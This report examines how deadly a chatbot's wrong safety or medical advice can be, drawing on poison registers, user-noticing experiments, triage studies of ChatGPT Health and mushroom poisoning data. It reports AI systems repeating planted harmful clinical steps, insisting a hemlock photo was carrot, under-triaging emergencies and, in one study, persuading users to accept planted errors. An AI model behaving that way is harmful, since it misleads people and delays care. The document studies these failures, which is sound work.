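Death certificates count only the dead, so they can't show what share of people who make a dangerous mistake die from it. The National Safety Council gives a rate of 22.3 poisoning deaths per 100,000 people, but that population includes all US residents, most of whom did nothing dangerous. Estimating the chance that a wrong answer about generators kills requires knowing how many people run one in a garage, and nobody counts those who do so unharmed. Reports on diving deaths have the same gap, since nobody keeps a full count of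 dives.

Suppose that 100 people a year die after running a generator in an enclosed space. If 1,000 households do this, there is roughly one death for every ten households. If 100,000 do it, there is one for every 1,000. A survey asking people where they ran their generators during the last power cut would narrow that range far more cheaply than better death records would. Without such a survey, we can tell from the death count that the hazard is real and roughly how big it is, but not how deadly a single mistake is.

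### No register records the use of AI

None of these registers publishes a category for people who had consulted an AI system. The NPDS reasons cover what happened and whether it was intentional, but not who advised the person. The 16 kinds of medicine error that Gummin and colleagues list include confused units and tenfold doses, but not errors in the instructions a person had read. The hospital register collects housing status, military service and psychiatric history, and in 2024 it added "perceived dietary, wellness, or lifestyle benefits" as a reason for deliberate exposure. That reason fits the man who ate bromide fairly well, but his entry would still not have mentioned ChatGPT. The Irish categories and the American death figures have no category for AI advice either.

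Staff may still hear about chatbots, as they did in Paris, and a specialist can mention them in the notes. But notes are hard to count across two million cases, and they often lack detail. The doctors who reviewed child deaths for the 2022 report complained that in many cases neither the reason code nor the written account captured the circumstances.

The absence of AI deaths from these records is therefore no evidence that there were none. A rise or fall in poisonings cannot show whether AI errors have killed people either, because new products, drug supplies and reporting habits also change the totals. Estimates of how deadly an AI error is have to rely on accidents that had other causes.

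Poison-centre fatality rates are a reasonable guide to how toxic a substance is, but a weaker guide to what happens when people follow wrong advice, because they behave differently. A child who finds a bottle takes one swallow, while the man who trusted what he had read ate bromide for three months. People who follow advice may take more of a substance, take it for longer and seek help later, because they believe they are doing the right thing. Each of these would make the true fatality rate higher than the poison-centre rate.

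One extra field would help by recording whether the person consulted an AI system, and whether they did so before or after the exposure. An answer read before may have caused the accident, while one read afterwards may have delayed treatment, and a developer would fix those faults differently. The change looks feasible, since NPDS added a new substance code in 2022. Centres upload a typical case in about five minutes, so a cluster could show up within days. The annual figures are much slower. Each year's report usually appears the following December, according to America's Poison Centers' *Annual Reports* page, and most of the chatbots involved would have been replaced by then.

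### Grading harm when there is nothing to count

Some topics have no usable records. For example, no register counts people who stayed at home with a stroke because a chatbot attributed their symptoms to tiredness. For such topics, experts can grade the likely harm using the World Health Organization (WHO) classes, which run from mild to death.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* shows the scale in use. The researchers took 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and wrote bad next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest after missing the diagnosis. Clinicians independently graded each step by the harm it could do. The researchers then gave the cases and the bad advice to 21 configurations of eight AI models and told the models to do their own analysis. They ran each case 20 times and measured how often the models repeated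 the harmful steps.

On average, the models repeated 58.4% of the steps in the mild class, 54.6% in the moderate class, 41.0% in the severe class and 32.1% in the potentially fatal class. GPT-4o, one of the two weakest models, with LLaMA-3.3-70B, repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps, while the high-reasoning version of Gemini 3 Pro repeated 11.1%. Counting only the steps that a model repeated in more than half of its runs lowered the average for potentially fatal steps to 5.3%.

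Newer models have since replaced most of these, so the percentages matter less than the pattern. In 14 of the 21 configurations, the rate fell at every step up in severity, which is another reason not to judge a model's deadly errors by its average score. The study covered only cases where a user posing as a doctor introduced the bad idea, so it didn't measure wrong answers in general. Ordinary people also introduce bad ideas, as when someone running a generator might ask, "It's fine with the door open, isn't it?"

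The WHO class "Death" is of limited use for ranking because it shows that an error could kill, but not how often. Swallowing a household cleaner and breathing generator exhaust could both be graded "Death", although the records suggest that their case fatality rates differ widely. Graders could also estimate how many of 1,000 people who acted on an answer would die. They will guess better if they first see a few topics with known figures, such as cleaning products and fumes.

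Graders also need to agree on what each class means, and the NPDS definitions are a practical guide. A minor effect is barely bothersome and passes quickly. A moderate effect usually needs treatment but doesn't threaten life, and a major effect threatens life or leaves significant lasting disability. These match mild, moderate and severe closely enough that topics with and without records can share a scale. A toddler swallowing window cleaner would probably be graded "none" for the usual result but might be graded "death" for the worst plausible one, so graders should also settle beforehand which of the two they are grading.

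## Testing whether ordinary users notice the error

Even a deadly error can't hurt someone who spots it before acting. An experiment can measure directly how many ordinary readers spot it. Developers would find this hard to guess, because anyone who knows that a generator in a garage can kill will struggle to imagine reading the wrong answer without that knowledge. Poison-centre records are no help either, because most callers already suspect a problem.

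### Designing the experiment

Suppose the topic is running a generator during a power cut. The researchers write a question and two answers, one with the false claim that a generator can run in a garage if the door stays open, and one with the official advice to keep it outdoors. The answers should match in length, tone and number of links, or readers may react to the style instead of the error. For *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had a chatbot generate correct and incorrect answers to the same questions, then trimmed words and links until the two versions had a similar structure.

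Besides matching the style, the test set needs some correct answers that give permission, such as one saying that the generator can run in the yard 20 feet from the house, and some wrong answers that forbid something safe. Without them, a reader who rejects every risky-sounding suggestion would look like an expert, because deadly wrong answers often permit something that the correct answer forbids.

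Experts then mark every answer without knowing which version the researchers think is correct. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, took similar care in a trial of chatbots as medical helpers. Three doctors revised ten scenarios until they agreed unanimously on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain them. Researchers should drop any question whose answer the experts can't agree on.

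Next, each layperson sees only one version of each question, chosen at random, and about half of the answers are correct. The participant then decides whether to follow the advice, ignore it or look for more information. Anyone who wants more information gets a web browser and then makes a final choice, because checking prevents harm only if it leads to the right decision. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of this research, distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Nearly all the studies it covers measured reliance, but few measured doubt directly. Recording all three would show whether people never doubted a wrong answer or doubted it but failed to find the truth.

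The researchers shouldn't tell participants beforehand that the study is about errors. People who are trying to get something done seldom judge whether a statement is true unless something prompts them, so asking "Is this answer correct?" would make them more suspicious than usual. Asking "What would you do?" is closer to real life. Afterwards, the researchers must tell everyone which answers were wrong and check that they have understood, or some participants might go home believing that it is safe to run a generator in a garage.

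If 100 people read a wrong answer and about half reject it, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points. With 400 readers, it falls to about five. Using several questions per topic also matters, because any single question may be unusually easy or hard. In Yazan and colleagues' study, participants did far worse on a question about internet access as a human right than on the other five.

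### Why rejected correct answers count

Scoring people by the share of wrong answers they reject would give full marks to someone who rejects every answer, as these invented figures show.

| Readers | Wrong answers rejected (of 100) | Correct answers rejected (of 100) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distrust everything | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 0 |
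| Are nervous about the topic | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Know a little about the topic | 70 | 10 | 60 |

The nervous readers reject more of the wrong answers than readers who know a little, but they are worse at telling wrong answers from right ones. Subtracting the share of correct answers rejected from the share of wrong answers rejected removes most of the credit readers get for distrusting every answer, so the difference is a fairer way to compare how visible errors are on different topics. The share of wrong answers rejected is still worth keeping because it better indicates how many people would avoid harm.

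Psychologists make the same separation with signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. Its usual score is d′ = z(H) − z(F). Here H is the share of wrong answers rejected and F is the share of correct answers rejected. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The nervous readers score about 1.0 and those who know a little score about 1.8. (The formula doesn't work with shares of exactly 0 or 100%, so researchers adjust those slightly.)

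Rejecting a correct answer can also kill, as it might have done if the family in Indonesia had dismissed ChatGPT's warning.

### People rarely check the right answers

Yazan and colleagues come closest to this design, although their questions were trivia. They recruited 199 people online and gave each of them six multiple-choice questions, with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot's answers were correct for three questions, chosen at random, and wrong for the rest. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a web search button or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

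In the researchers' model, a participant whose trust in the chatbot was one standard deviation higher had about 70% better odds of choosing the right option when the chatbot was right, and about 30% worse odds when it was wrong. When the researchers pooled all the answers, the two effects cancelled out and trust seemed not to matter, so an experiment that reported only overall accuracy would have missed both effects.

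Believing that a question was too hard for the chatbot helped people reject wrong answers, but it also made them reject correct ones.

Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opened any. People were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right, so apparently little in the wrong answers prompted them to search. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, but those who opened more ordinary web pages were not.

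That last result may not carry over to safety questions, because the researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict. Many safety questions have a clear official answer, though someone checking the garage advice could still find the British leaflet that seems to confirm it. The sample also excludes anyone unwilling to install tracking software. The researchers asked about trust after the questions, so using the chatbot may have affected the replies.

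### Some people notice and still give in

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied how people behave when a chatbot gives them wrong information. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, and planted plausible misinformation in the chatbot's answers. The participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The article task had 11 planted errors and the trip task had 20. Software logged every click, scroll, keypress, copy and paste.

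The researchers grouped similar stretches of activity and compared them with how much the errors had affected each person's finished work. In the trip task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot pasted text, often whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute and left it unedited. Those who relied on it less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised what they had pasted. Nobody in the most reliant groups read carefully at the start of the article and trip tasks.

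In the most worrying pattern, nine people in the survival task paused, typed objections such as "But there is no air on the moon?" and then accepted the chatbot's ranking. One wrote that the chatbot "convinced me" after they had discussed their disagreement. The researchers had told the chatbot to stick to its errors and justify them, which made it less likely to correct itself than many real systems. Even so, the experiment should end with a decision, because if participants were asked only "Did anything seem wrong?", these people would count as having noticed the error even though it would still have harmed them.

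The study can't show what share of errors ordinary users notice. The researchers scored how the errors affected the finished work, but didn't count correct statements that careful participants rejected. Participants also had only 15 minutes per task and were told to use the chatbot, and a mistake about Copenhagen ticket prices would not have harmed them. People might check an answer more carefully if it could hurt them.

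### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues tested health advice with a much larger and more representative group of 1,298 adults in the UK. They asked each participant to imagine having one of ten medical problems at home, choose a course of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions that influenced their choice. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

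| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots chose the right action no more often than the control group, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

Part of the loss came from users' first messages, which left out important information in 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. But the chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, and many users failed to pick it out. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists were only slightly better, with 38.7% correct. This comparison is the trial's best evidence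 on whether ordinary users notice errors, and it suggests that they had little ability to separate good suggestions from bad ones.

Two users sent a chatbot very similar messages describing symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The user who got the right advice had mentioned the worst headache of their life, Riddle reports in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). The user told to lie down had no way of knowing that a slightly different description would have led the chatbot to recommend emergency care.

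The trial ran from August to October 2024, and OpenAI told Riddle it had since corrected some of the problems in the version tested. Newer models will do better when tested without users, but Bean and colleagues say it's unclear whether people using them will also do better. The participants also weren't really ill, and fear might make a patient more careful or more eager to hear that nothing is wrong.

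The researchers also tried replacing the laypeople with AI systems playing patients, which would be much cheaper. The simulated patients chose the right action 57.3% of the time, much more often than the real participants did, and behaved far too uniformly. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten runs were right or all ten were wrong. The simulations only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard, so a developer who wants to know what laypeople notice will have to test real users.

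### Nobody has compared topics

Ranking topics this way requires knowing whether people notice errors about generators more often than errors about medicines. Blanchard and colleagues looked for research on this, but none of the studies they reviewed had varied the subject while keeping the rest of the design the same. Studies of medical answers, for example, tested no other subject. Liu and colleagues used three subjects but gave each a different kind of task, so the scores don't show which subject's errors were hardest to notice.

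*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* describes experiments that come close to testing this. The researchers presented wrong AI decisions in familiar and unfamiliar areas, and expected people to notice the errors in familiar areas. One wrong decision was that someone was under the legal driving limit after quickly drinking ten units of alcohol on an empty stomach. However, participants predicted the system's decisions and rated its explanations rather than deciding whether to drive.

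In a survey by Todkar (2026), *The Transparency Trap*, 52 participants rated their trust in short passages about medicine, finance and AI. They trusted the medical passages most, at 4.15 out of 5 against about 3.85 for the others. Higher trust could make medical errors harder to catch, but Todkar didn't plant any errors, so the survey didn't test this.

Until somebody runs the comparison, any topic's detectability score will be partly a judgement, but it can at least be based on the features that seem to expose or hide errors.

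### What gives an error away

In January 2026 a YouTuber called Kristi described how a friend had sent ChatGPT a photo of an unknown plant. *Woman 'nearly died' after ChatGPT gave her incorrect advice over poisonous plant* (Rosemurgey, 2026) gives the fullest account. ChatGPT replied that it was confident the plant was carrot foliage because of its feathery leaves, but it listed several lookalikes, including poison hemlock, which can be fatal if eaten. When the friend asked directly whether it was hemlock, ChatGPT repeatedly said no, explaining that the plant lacked hemlock's smooth, hollow stem with purple blotches, although her photo seemed to show one.

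The friend also asked Kristi, who put the photo into Google Lens, an image search tool, which immediately identified the plant as hemlock. When the friend sent the same pictures in a new ChatGPT window, ChatGPT warned that the plant was poisonous. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Nearly Kills' Woman After Falsely Claiming Poisonous Plant is Safe* opens by stating that the woman ate the plant, but the rest describes a near miss, as Rosemurgey does.

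When two answers disagree, even a reader who knows nothing about plants can tell that at least one is wrong. The friend got the second answer only by starting a new conversation, since further questions in the original one had produced more reassurance. If a chatbot misidentified plants at random one time in five, two new conversations would both be wrong only one time in 25. But if it misread a particular photo every time, asking again would just make the user more confident in the wrong answer.

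Users are safer when they can easily check an answer independently. Illinois Extension (2026), a university advisory service, points out that wild carrot has a solid green, hairy stem, while poison hemlock has red splotches on its stem. Anyone holding the plant can check for these differences. A green stem wouldn't prove that a plant is safe to eat, but splotches are reason enough to leave it alone. ChatGPT had named nearly the same test and then got the result wrong, so the check is independent only if users look at the stem themselves.

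Knowing the subject also helps. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people about ChatGPT for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*. Most said they could judge its accuracy on subjects they already knew, while others relied on outside checks. But people can overestimate what they know. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who felt more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers.

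Users notice many everyday errors quickly, such as when code crashes or a train doesn't exist. When the wrong answer is about a poison, the first sign of the error may be a symptom, which appears after the person has already acted on the answer.

### What hides an error

A wrong answer written fluently lacks the clumsiness that might make a reader suspicious. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), researchers showed people medical answers written by doctors and by AI. Participants couldn't reliably tell them apart, and they rated even the low-accuracy AI answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors'.

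Tone may also affect whether users notice an error, but the evidence is mixed. Yazan and colleagues gave half their participants a chatbot that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" These participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, although their accuracy didn't fall significantly. Blanchard and colleagues list an experiment by Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin in which politeness made people less susceptible to a chatbot's errors.

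A precise number is hard to doubt without something to compare it with. A person who has never looked up a safe distance for a generator has no reason to prefer 20 feet to 5, and both look like figures from an official source. The same is true of medicine doses. Researchers could test whether precision makes an error harder to notice by telling some participants to run a generator "close to the house" and others to run it "5 feet from the house".

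Errors should also be harder to notice on topics that people deal with only once. Someone who cooks every day can check an answer about salt in soup against experience, but someone using a borrowed generator in their first long power cut has no such experience, and a mistake may kill them before they gain any.

### Whether warnings change behaviour

If users can't spot an error, a developer could warn them that errors happen. General warnings are easy to add, but Blanchard and colleagues found that these had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods reviewed. In a trial by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Those who saw the standard warning that it can make mistakes took its advice about as often as those who didn't. Spearing and colleagues made people more sceptical of AI in general, but a specific piece of AI-generated misinformation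 still influenced them just as much.

Making the warning more prominent may not help. Todkar tested disclaimers in small type, in bold and in a banner at the top, and found no significant difference in how much people said the disclaimers had influenced them. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which made them trust the answer more. There is good reason to distrust this kind of question, though, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.40 from those who saw one in bold.

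*Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment with about 200 people. Of those who had been warned, 93% reported noticing errors in an AI system's results, compared with 81.6% of those who had not. The researchers concluded that warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI system's biases. The gap is real but fairly small, and some of the warned group may have reported errors because they expected to find them.

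A warning can also reduce overreliance by making people suspicious of everything. Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people doing logic and estimation problems. According to Blanchard and colleagues, all three measures reduced overreliance in at least some cases, but they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. In the table of invented readers, that would be like moving people from the first row towards the second.

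Specific help looks more promising. Blanchard and colleagues report that people caught more errors in three kinds of task when they had a description of where the AI system tended to fail. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, but explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. For the hemlock photo, a specific warning might say that chatbots can confuse plants in the carrot family and that the user should compare the stem with a botanical guide. Researchers could test this warning by adding it to half the answers in the experiment. A useful warning would lead people to reject more wrong answers without also rejecting more correct ones.

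## Comparing the time to harm with the time left for treatment

Someone who has acted on a wrong answer may still survive if they notice the mistake and reach help while treatment can still work. Their chances depend on more than how soon the harm follows. Fast harm leaves no time to check the answer, but slow harm can be just as deadly if the person feels well until treatment can no longer do much.

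### The chance of being too late

The same idea as a formula:

P(too late) = P(time to notice + time to reach care > rescue window)

Time is measured from when the person acts. "Care" means whatever stops the harm, such as a hospital drug or fresh air. The time to harm affects the result indirectly, because the first injury often makes people notice that something is wrong.

Suppose the total delay follows an exponential distribution, in which many people react quickly and a few take very long. If the mean delay is m hours, the chance of missing a window of W hours is e^(−W/m). With a mean of 12 hours, people miss a 24-hour window 14% of the time and a one-hour window 92% of the time. These delays and those in the table are invented.

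| Rescue window | Too late, mean delay 12 hours | Too late, mean delay 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 72% |
| 6 hours | 61% | 14% |
| 24 hours | 14% | 0.03% |

An answer can shorten the delay before treatment by naming the first symptom to watch for and the number to call, although a developer can't lengthen the treatment window itself. This helps a lot when the window is 24 hours and much less when it is one hour.

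The exponential curve can understate the risk of silent hazards because it assumes that some people notice almost at once. Suppose nobody feels anything for ten hours, and people then take two more hours on average to get help. The mean delay is still 12 hours. With an eight-hour window, everyone is too late, compared with 51% under the exponential curve. With a 24-hour window, only about one person in 1,000 is too late, compared with 14%. A ranking therefore needs to include the length of the silent period as well as the average delay.

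Real treatment windows also close gradually. The formula gives the chance of missing the useful period for treatment, not the chance of death, because people can survive after arriving late or die despite arriving early.

### Carbon monoxide

Carbon monoxide from a generator in a garage can leave a victim unable to act within minutes, while the poisoning is still treatable. Treatment is simple at first, since the victim only has to leave the building and then breathe oxygen. In fresh air, the blood loses half its carbon monoxide in roughly four to six hours, and oxygen through a tight mask shortens that to little more than an hour. But a person who has collapsed can't walk outside, so unless someone else is there to help, the time left for treatment ends when the victim can no longer act.

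Suppose the family has 15 minutes and would take an hour on average to realise that something is wrong. They would be too late 78% of the time. An alarm that cut the average delay to three minutes would reduce that to less than 1%. A chatbot that gets the garage question wrong but tells the owner to fit an alarm could therefore do far less harm than one that gives only the wrong answer.

A faulty heater that leaks carbon monoxide leaves far more time for treatment, though the victim may mistake the symptoms for flu. Each time they leave the house, they may have another chance to get help, but they can use it only if they have a correct explanation of the symptoms.

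### Botulism from home canning

Botulism is a paralysing illness caused by a toxin that certain bacteria make in food sealed from air. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that boiling jars of green beans in water is enough to preserve them. The bacteria's spores survive boiling, and green beans aren't acidic enough to stop them growing, so the jars need a pressure canner, which gets hotter. Contaminated beans may look, smell and taste normal.

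The jars may then sit in a cupboard for months, during which the owner can easily correct the mistake by throwing them away. Symptoms usually begin 12 to 36 hours after someone eats the food, but this can range from a few hours to several days. Blurred or double vision, drooping eyelids and slurred speech tend to come first. Weakness then spreads down the body and can stop the breathing muscles.

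Doctors treat botulism with an antitoxin, which neutralises toxin still in the blood but can't help nerves that the toxin has already reached. The antitoxin can therefore prevent paralysis if given early, but can't reverse it. A ventilator can keep a paralysed patient alive while the nerves recover, which may take weeks or months. Doctors therefore have more time to prevent death than to prevent a long illness, provided the patient reaches a hospital before breathing fails.

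To put rough numbers on this, suppose the silent period lasts 24 hours, the patient then takes another 12 hours on average to get treatment, and antitoxin is most useful within 48 hours of the meal. About 14% of patients would be too late. (Death cap mushrooms, some drug overdoses and decompression sickness can also start with a period in which the person feels fine.)

### "I have already done it. Is this an emergency?"

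People also ask chatbots for advice after they have eaten the meal, taken the dose or breathed the fumes. A falsely reassuring answer at that point adds to the delay before treatment. In the botulism example, advice to wait 12 hours would raise the share of patients who are too late for treatment from 14% to 37%, and advice to wait a full day would raise it to 100%.

A good answer can be short. Rutgers Health describes a pregnant 32-year-old who accidentally took her husband's antidepressant and asked an AI system what to do. Its answer was to call the national Poison Help line, and within minutes she was speaking to a specialist, who asked about the medicine and the stage of her pregnancy. A poison centre has a clear interest in publicising this story, but the advice used up almost none of the time she had left for treatment.

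Drummond reports in *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control* that the University of Virginia's poison centre can help more than 90% of callers at home. A chatbot that told everybody to stay at home would be right for most of them and look accurate on most tests, but it would miss every emergency. Drummond also warns that AI models don't reliably ask whether the patient is an adult or a child, and gives the example of an iron supplement that is safe for an adult but not for a three-year-old.

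Craig Smollin of the California poison service told the Oakdale Leader, in *Risk concerns when asking AI health questions*, that chatbots often give sound answers at first but unsafe ones when people ask the same thing in different ways. A frightened parent hoping to hear that a child is fine might do that without meaning to.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for personal health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it two days later. Their study, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), is the best-known test of whether a chatbot can recognise an emergency.

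The researchers wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with symptoms alone and one that also gave measurements such as blood results. They ran all 60 versions under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had offered an opinion such as "My friend said it's nothing serious", and whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of transport. Three doctors had independently set the right level of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

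In 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which was less urgent care than the doctors recommended. It recommended too much care in 65% of its responses to clear cases that needed only monitoring at home.

The 64 emergency responses covered only two conditions. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a shortage of insulin lets acid build up in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a separate test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health missed no emergencies in 128 responses. The miss rate across both sets is 17%, so the finding that it missed half of emergencies depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. The result is still worrying for a ranking of deadly errors, because the misses came in conditions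 that get worse over time. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified a sign of failing breathing but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

In borderline cases, where two levels of urgency were acceptable, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of responses that changed level from 3.3% to 13.3%. Most of the changed responses were still at an acceptable level.

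The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* lists 39 scenarios, including the extra tests, and none is a poisoning or an overdose. The closest are side effects of ordinary medicines. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* (2026) describes language models' diagnostic performance in toxicology as largely untested, so the 52% can't be used as a miss rate for swallowed pills or exhaust fumes.

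### Objections to the test, and OpenAI's reply

In the test, ChatGPT Health had to choose one letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and answer even if it would normally ask for more. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much those rules mattered. They gave six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the basic version of each of the 60 cases, and varied the wording and the form of the answer.

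| Format, same four emergency cases | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original question, one letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 50% |
| Patient's own style, one letter | 21% |

In every miss among the free answers to patient-style questions, the AI advised the patient to get seen the same day, but the AI judges had to score this as "within 24 to 48 hours". That difference is large for someone who has eight hours to get treatment. Many of the answers were also conditional. For example, a diabetic patient was told to test their blood now and go to hospital if the result was high or they couldn't test. A doctor who reviewed a small sample rated 20 of 23 answers safe and did not agree with the original study that the asthma case required an emergency department.

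These results are a good reason not to treat 52% as the share of emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses in ordinary use. They don't show that the product was safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't access it and tested other models. And a conditional plan works only if the patient follows it.

*ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports a related objection from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said that the product is for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it at the time. The point about conversations is fair for an illness that develops over a day, but much weaker for a family breathing generator exhaust, because the first line of the first reply needs to tell them to get everyone outside.

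OpenAI had changed the model behind ordinary free accounts by July, when CBS News reported the rollout of Health in ChatGPT (*ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*). OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. Doctors on OpenAI's panel found fewer missed warning signs in its answers than in those of older models or other doctors. The post does not give the rate of missed emergencies, which is the figure needed here.

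*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, an independent test of breathing problems, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. The cases differ from the January ones, so the drop from 52% to ChatGPT-5.5's 8% doesn't measure progress. Even 8% is a high rate when the patient can't breathe.

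Users get little help in noticing when a chatbot underestimates an emergency. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 psychiatric emergencies that chatbots rated as less urgent than they were. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 cases.

Still, a bad answer delays treatment only if the person would otherwise have sought help sooner. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of studies on older models, found that laypeople chose the right level of care 47% to 62% of the time on average, compared with 58% to 70% for language models. For many people the alternative to a chatbot is their own guess, which may be worse, but a bad answer can do more harm to someone who would otherwise have phoned a poison centre.

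### Two online tools for poisonings

Two American websites, webPOISONCONTROL and PoisonHelp, give advice after someone has been exposed to a poison. Both ask for the substance, the person's age and whether there are symptoms, and webPOISONCONTROL also asks for the amount and the person's weight. In a 2026 conference poster, *How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree with a Poison Control*, Chary, Reid and Litovitz ran 800 real poison-centre cases through both sites and compared the results with the centre's decisions.

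| Centre's decision | Tool | Stay home | Go to hospital | Call a poison centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home (740 cases) | webPOISONCONTROL | 496 | 9 | 235 |
| Home (740 cases) | PoisonHelp | 137 | 0 | 603 |
| Hospital (60 cases) | webPOISONCONTROL | 3 | 5 | 52 |
| Hospital (60 cases) | PoisonHelp | 1 | 0 | 59 |

The tools rarely recommended going straight to hospital, but they recommended phoning a specialist for nearly all the people who needed a hospital. The call normally delays treatment by minutes, whereas wrong advice to "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours" can use up all the time left for treatment. The four hospital cases in which the tools recommended staying at home look fairly harmless. Chary and colleagues judged that the centre had been too cautious in two of them. The other two were a non-urgent psychiatric assessment and a toddler who had swallowed an object and went home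 after an X-ray.

Simple agreement would be a bad way to score these tools. Telling all 800 people to stay at home would match the centre 93% of the time, compared with 63% for webPOISONCONTROL and 17% for PoisonHelp, but it would keep all 60 hospital cases at home.

The evidence is favourable but limited. There were no dangerous misses among 60 hospital cases, but by the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 5%. The sample came from a single centre and leans towards mild cases, because the researchers excluded self-harm, mixed substances and people already on their way to hospital. Toxicologists entered the details, whereas a panicking parent might enter the wrong product or amount. The poster also carries webPOISONCONTROL's name and a contact address at the website that hosts the tool, so the researchers had an interest in a good result.

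Sending people to the phone can also delay care. PoisonHelp referred 603 people to a poison centre who turned out to need only home care. If a chatbot with a billion users did the same, the calls could overwhelm poison centres, as they have in France. Everyone would then wait longer for care, including the caller with an hour left for treatment.

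## Wild mushrooms, scored on all three measures

People without training ask chatbots "What mushroom is this, and can I eat it?", often with a photo, and then decide on their own whether to cook it. A few species that contain amatoxins, such as the death cap, cause most of the deaths. These poisons stop liver cells from making proteins, and cooking doesn't destroy them. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 90% of mushroom deaths worldwide to amatoxins. The mushrooms can look and taste like safe ones, according to the California Department of Public Health's *Poisonous Wild Mushrooms*, and even people with years of experience sometimes confuse the two.

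### One death in 10, or one in 2,600

After unusually heavy rain in late November 2025, death caps and their relatives came up in large numbers around San Francisco Bay. The California Poison Control System normally hears of fewer than five suspected amatoxin poisonings a year, but it heard of 39 between 18 November and 17 March. Four of those patients died, three received liver transplants and 32 recovered. By 19 May the state had counted 50 cases, with four deaths and at least four transplants. The case fatality was therefore 10% in March and 8% in May, compared with 10% to 20% in earlier groups of patients.

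National records make mushrooms look hundreds of times safer. *Mushroom poisoning epidemiology in the United States* (2018) counts 133,700 exposures in the National Poison Data System and 52 deaths, or 0.04%. (When Public Citizen (2024) repeated these figures, it dated them 1999 to 2019. The original paper covers 1999 to 2016, and its average of 7,428 exposures a year fits only those 18 years.)

The gap comes from what each source counts as a case.

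| What counts as a case | Cases | Deaths | Deaths per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported mushroom exposure, US, 1999–2016 | 133,700 | 52 | 1 in 2,600 |
| The same, leaving out children under six | about 50,800 | at most 52 | at most 1 in 980 |
| Liver injury after eating wild mushrooms, California, to March 2026 | 39 | 4 | 1 in 10 |

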